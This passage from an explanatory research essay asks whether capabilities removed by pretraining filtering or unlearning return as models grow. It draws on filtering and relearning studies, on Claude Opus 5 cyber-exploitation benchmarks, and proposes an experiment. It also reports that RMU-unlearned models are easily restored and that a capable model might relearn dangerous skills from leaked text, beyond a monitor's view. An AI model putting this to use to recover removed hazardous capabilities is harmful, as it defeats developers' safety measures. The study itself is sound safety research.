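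The larger figure is also less certain. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so an ordinary model with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend line beyond the measured points, though the trend itself does not.

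*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al.) found a trend in the same direction across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Models trained with filtering or with GRAM, which confines each subject to a removable module, fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects as size increased, but stayed about level with them on general text. Because the comparison is with models of the same size, the paper's compute ratios aren't comparable with the figure of 7,000. Only one model per method was trained at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion, so the results at those sizes have no margin of error.

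Whether larger models also resist relearning better depends on the measurement. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and the larger ones recovered less. But half a million tokens is about 22% of what an ordinary 50-million-parameter model is trained on for each subject, and 0.2% for a 5-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford instead measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to catch up, and larger models needed less as a share of pretraining compute. A model unlearned with RMU was even easier to restore. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with placeholders.

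### Why the gap might widen

Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models have already learned those, so more of their further improvement on virology comes from virology papers.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 10 on virology. In a small model, training on general English lowers the loss by 5.7, and training on virology papers lowers it by another 0.3. In a large model, the reductions are 6.5 and 1.0. The ordinary models finish at 4.0 and 2.5. Filtered models get only the general reduction, so they finish at 4.3 and 3.5. The gap between filtered and ordinary models is 0.3 at the small size and 1.0 at the large size, but the large filtered model still predicts virology better than the small filtered one.

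Roland and colleagues give a few examples that fit this account. In one, switching off the virology module raised the loss in a sentence about a herpes virus mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammar and common words. They chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples are weak evidence on their own.

A filtered model can therefore slowly regain a capability even as it falls further behind an ordinary model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, loss on medical text still fell with compute after filtering, but with an exponent β smaller than the ordinary model's α. If both lines stay straight, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). Suppose β is half of α. With 100 times the compute, the slowdown becomes ten times as large, but the filtered model also matches an ordinary model that had ten times the compute. This improvement may matter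 more than the slowdown to a developer worried about weapons, because danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how far it trails another model.

The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous capability from the few passages a filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes more text for a monitoring system to check.

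### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The closest thing to a test on a frontier model concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes whatever skill the model has at them to general improvement.

Attacking software involves finding a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use, and then writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to, for example, run the attacker's own code. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers both. It gives a model an entry point into a fully patched open-source program, with no hint about where a flaw might be. A crash that reveals a memory error earns 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next earns the full score of 1. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects.

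The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. Anthropic disabled its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' ability rather than their refusals.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a full exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
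| Firefox, attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz counts alone are weak evidence for the difference in exploitation. If the two models were equally good at it, chance would divide 17 exploits at least as unevenly as 4 and 13 about one time in 20. The Firefox test is much stronger evidence, with 131 full exploits in 250 attempts for Opus 5 and 221 for Mythos 5. But it provides little evidence about finding vulnerabilities, because Anthropic gave the models crashes that an earlier model had already found.

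The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more relevant to whether an omitted capability returns. Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8, without deliberate cyber training. It is less skilled at exploitation than Mythos 5, but it still has considerable skill.

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and found them about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-protected network, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These attacks combine common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody was actively defending the networks. Even so, they require a long series of correct decisions, so Opus 5's shortfall in exploits doesn't extend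 to every kind of attack.

### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic had tried a more active approach with an earlier model, Opus 4.7. According to ITPro, the company said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to lower them relative to its other abilities.

The outcome looks consistent with that aim. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi says the model is better than Opus 4.6 overall but has similar cyber capabilities. The Decoder reports a big leap in coding and a rise in accuracy from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. If cyber skill normally rises with coding skill, something may have held it back in this model.

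But in its announcement, Anthropic didn't explain how it tried to reduce these capabilities, which ones it targeted or how a version without the intervention scored. It could have left out training tasks, filtered data or used unlearning, and these methods would probably have different lasting effects. Without that version's scores, outsiders can't tell whether the intervention caused the flat scores.

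Cyber skill improved again in the next release, Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when both run without safeguards. The personal site cozypet gives scores of 73.1 for Opus 4.7 and 78.8 for Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. By the time of Opus 5, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the best models were close to the maximum score. The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is what we would expect if general progress restores cyber skill, but Anthropic may also have changed the training in other ways.

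### Other explanations for the Claude results

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 falls short of Mythos 5 on exploits because the company deliberately avoided training it on offensive tasks. This is plausible, but the models differ in more than their cyber training. SecurityWeek says Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, a publicly available version with safeguards. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and runs faster, so it may be a smaller model. He attributes its weaker performance on cyber offence only partly to the training it missed.

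Overall ability doesn't obviously explain the gap. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, well within the margin of error. But an index that averages many benchmarks could hide a difference in whatever skill exploit-writing needs most, such as keeping track of a program's memory over hundreds of steps.

Anthropic also designed or ran most of these tests itself and has an interest in showing that its precautions work. The Institute's results are an outside check, and they show a smaller gap than Anthropic's own tests do.

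The most important limitation is that skipping training tasks is very different from filtering pretraining data. Opus 5 learned from public web text and other sources up to May 2026, which presumably included explanations of software flaws and published exploits. Anthropic says it filtered the data in several ways, but doesn't say it removed security text. The model may therefore have read a great deal about exploits without practising them. Its progress shows how far general training can make up for missing practice, but not whether a model that had never read about security would do as well.

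### Facts and skills with common parts

Both the filtering experiments and the Claude results fit the hypothesis that general ability brings back omitted skills made up of common parts, but not arbitrary facts. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, follow a value through it and notice when a check is missing, all of which it can learn from ordinary programming. But it can't work out from programming skill alone which version of a particular product shipped with a particular flaw.

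General progress could help a model much less when it lacks a specific fact than when it is merely unreliable. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, so it completes 11% of attacks. If general progress raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes 60%. Now suppose that one step depends on a fact the model lacks and can guess only one time in ten. However reliable it becomes at the other nine steps, it can't complete more than 10% of attacks unless it looks the fact up.

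Exploits may fall between these cases, because they combine ordinary programming with specialised techniques for getting around a program's defences. That would explain why Opus 5 caught up first at finding flaws. But by the same arithmetic, Opus 5 may not be missing any training and may simply be slightly less reliable at each step, with the difference showing up only on longer tasks. If one model gets each step right 97% of the time and another 99%, they complete a three-step task 91% and 97% of the time, but a 30-step task 40% and 74% of the time. Opus 5's results on the simulated networks count against this explanation, since those attacks are long too.

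The filtering experiments support the part of the hypothesis about facts, since filtered models did poorly on hazardous biology unless the prompt supplied the relevant passage. The results from protein models are also consistent with the hypothesis. Filtering barely affected their predictions about influenza mutations, apparently because they had learned enough from other proteins.

Whether an omitted capability comes back depends on whether the remaining training data contain enough to work out the answer. The labels "fact" and "skill" capture this difference only roughly. Rathi and Radford cite Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can infer hidden structure from evidence scattered across their training data. A fact that leaves such traces could come back, while a skill that depends on many arbitrary details, such as the quirks of one manufacturer's equipment,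 could stay missing.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the hypothesis by independently varying the pretraining text and the later training tasks. At each of several sizes, they would pretrain one model on text that includes computer security and another on text that replaces this material with other topics. Both would get the same general training in programming. Researchers would then train one copy of each on security tasks and another on the same number of unrelated tasks. This would give four models at each size, all trained with the same compute.

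The tests would need to cover:

- facts about particular software flaws, including invented ones that the researchers had added only to the security text
- finding flaws in programs written after the training data were collected
- exploiting those flaws, both with and without a manual on the relevant techniques
- ordinary programming tasks with as many steps as the exploits

If the hypothesis is right, models that never read about security should stay near chance on the invented facts at every size, but get steadily closer to the other models at finding flaws as size increases. The manual should also help them most with exploits. If their scores on the invented facts rise with size, the filter must have let some of the text through, because nobody could infer those facts from anything else.

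The ordinary programming tasks would help explain a result like Opus 5's. If a model without security practice fell behind on exploits but not on equally long programming tasks, the missing practice would be the likely cause. If it fell behind on both, lower general reliability would be a better explanation.

The main obstacle is the cost of training larger models, since models as small as those in most filtering experiments probably can't write real exploits under any conditions. Researchers could start with very simple programs on an invented machine. Small models might learn to attack these programs, and the attacks would be useless against real software.
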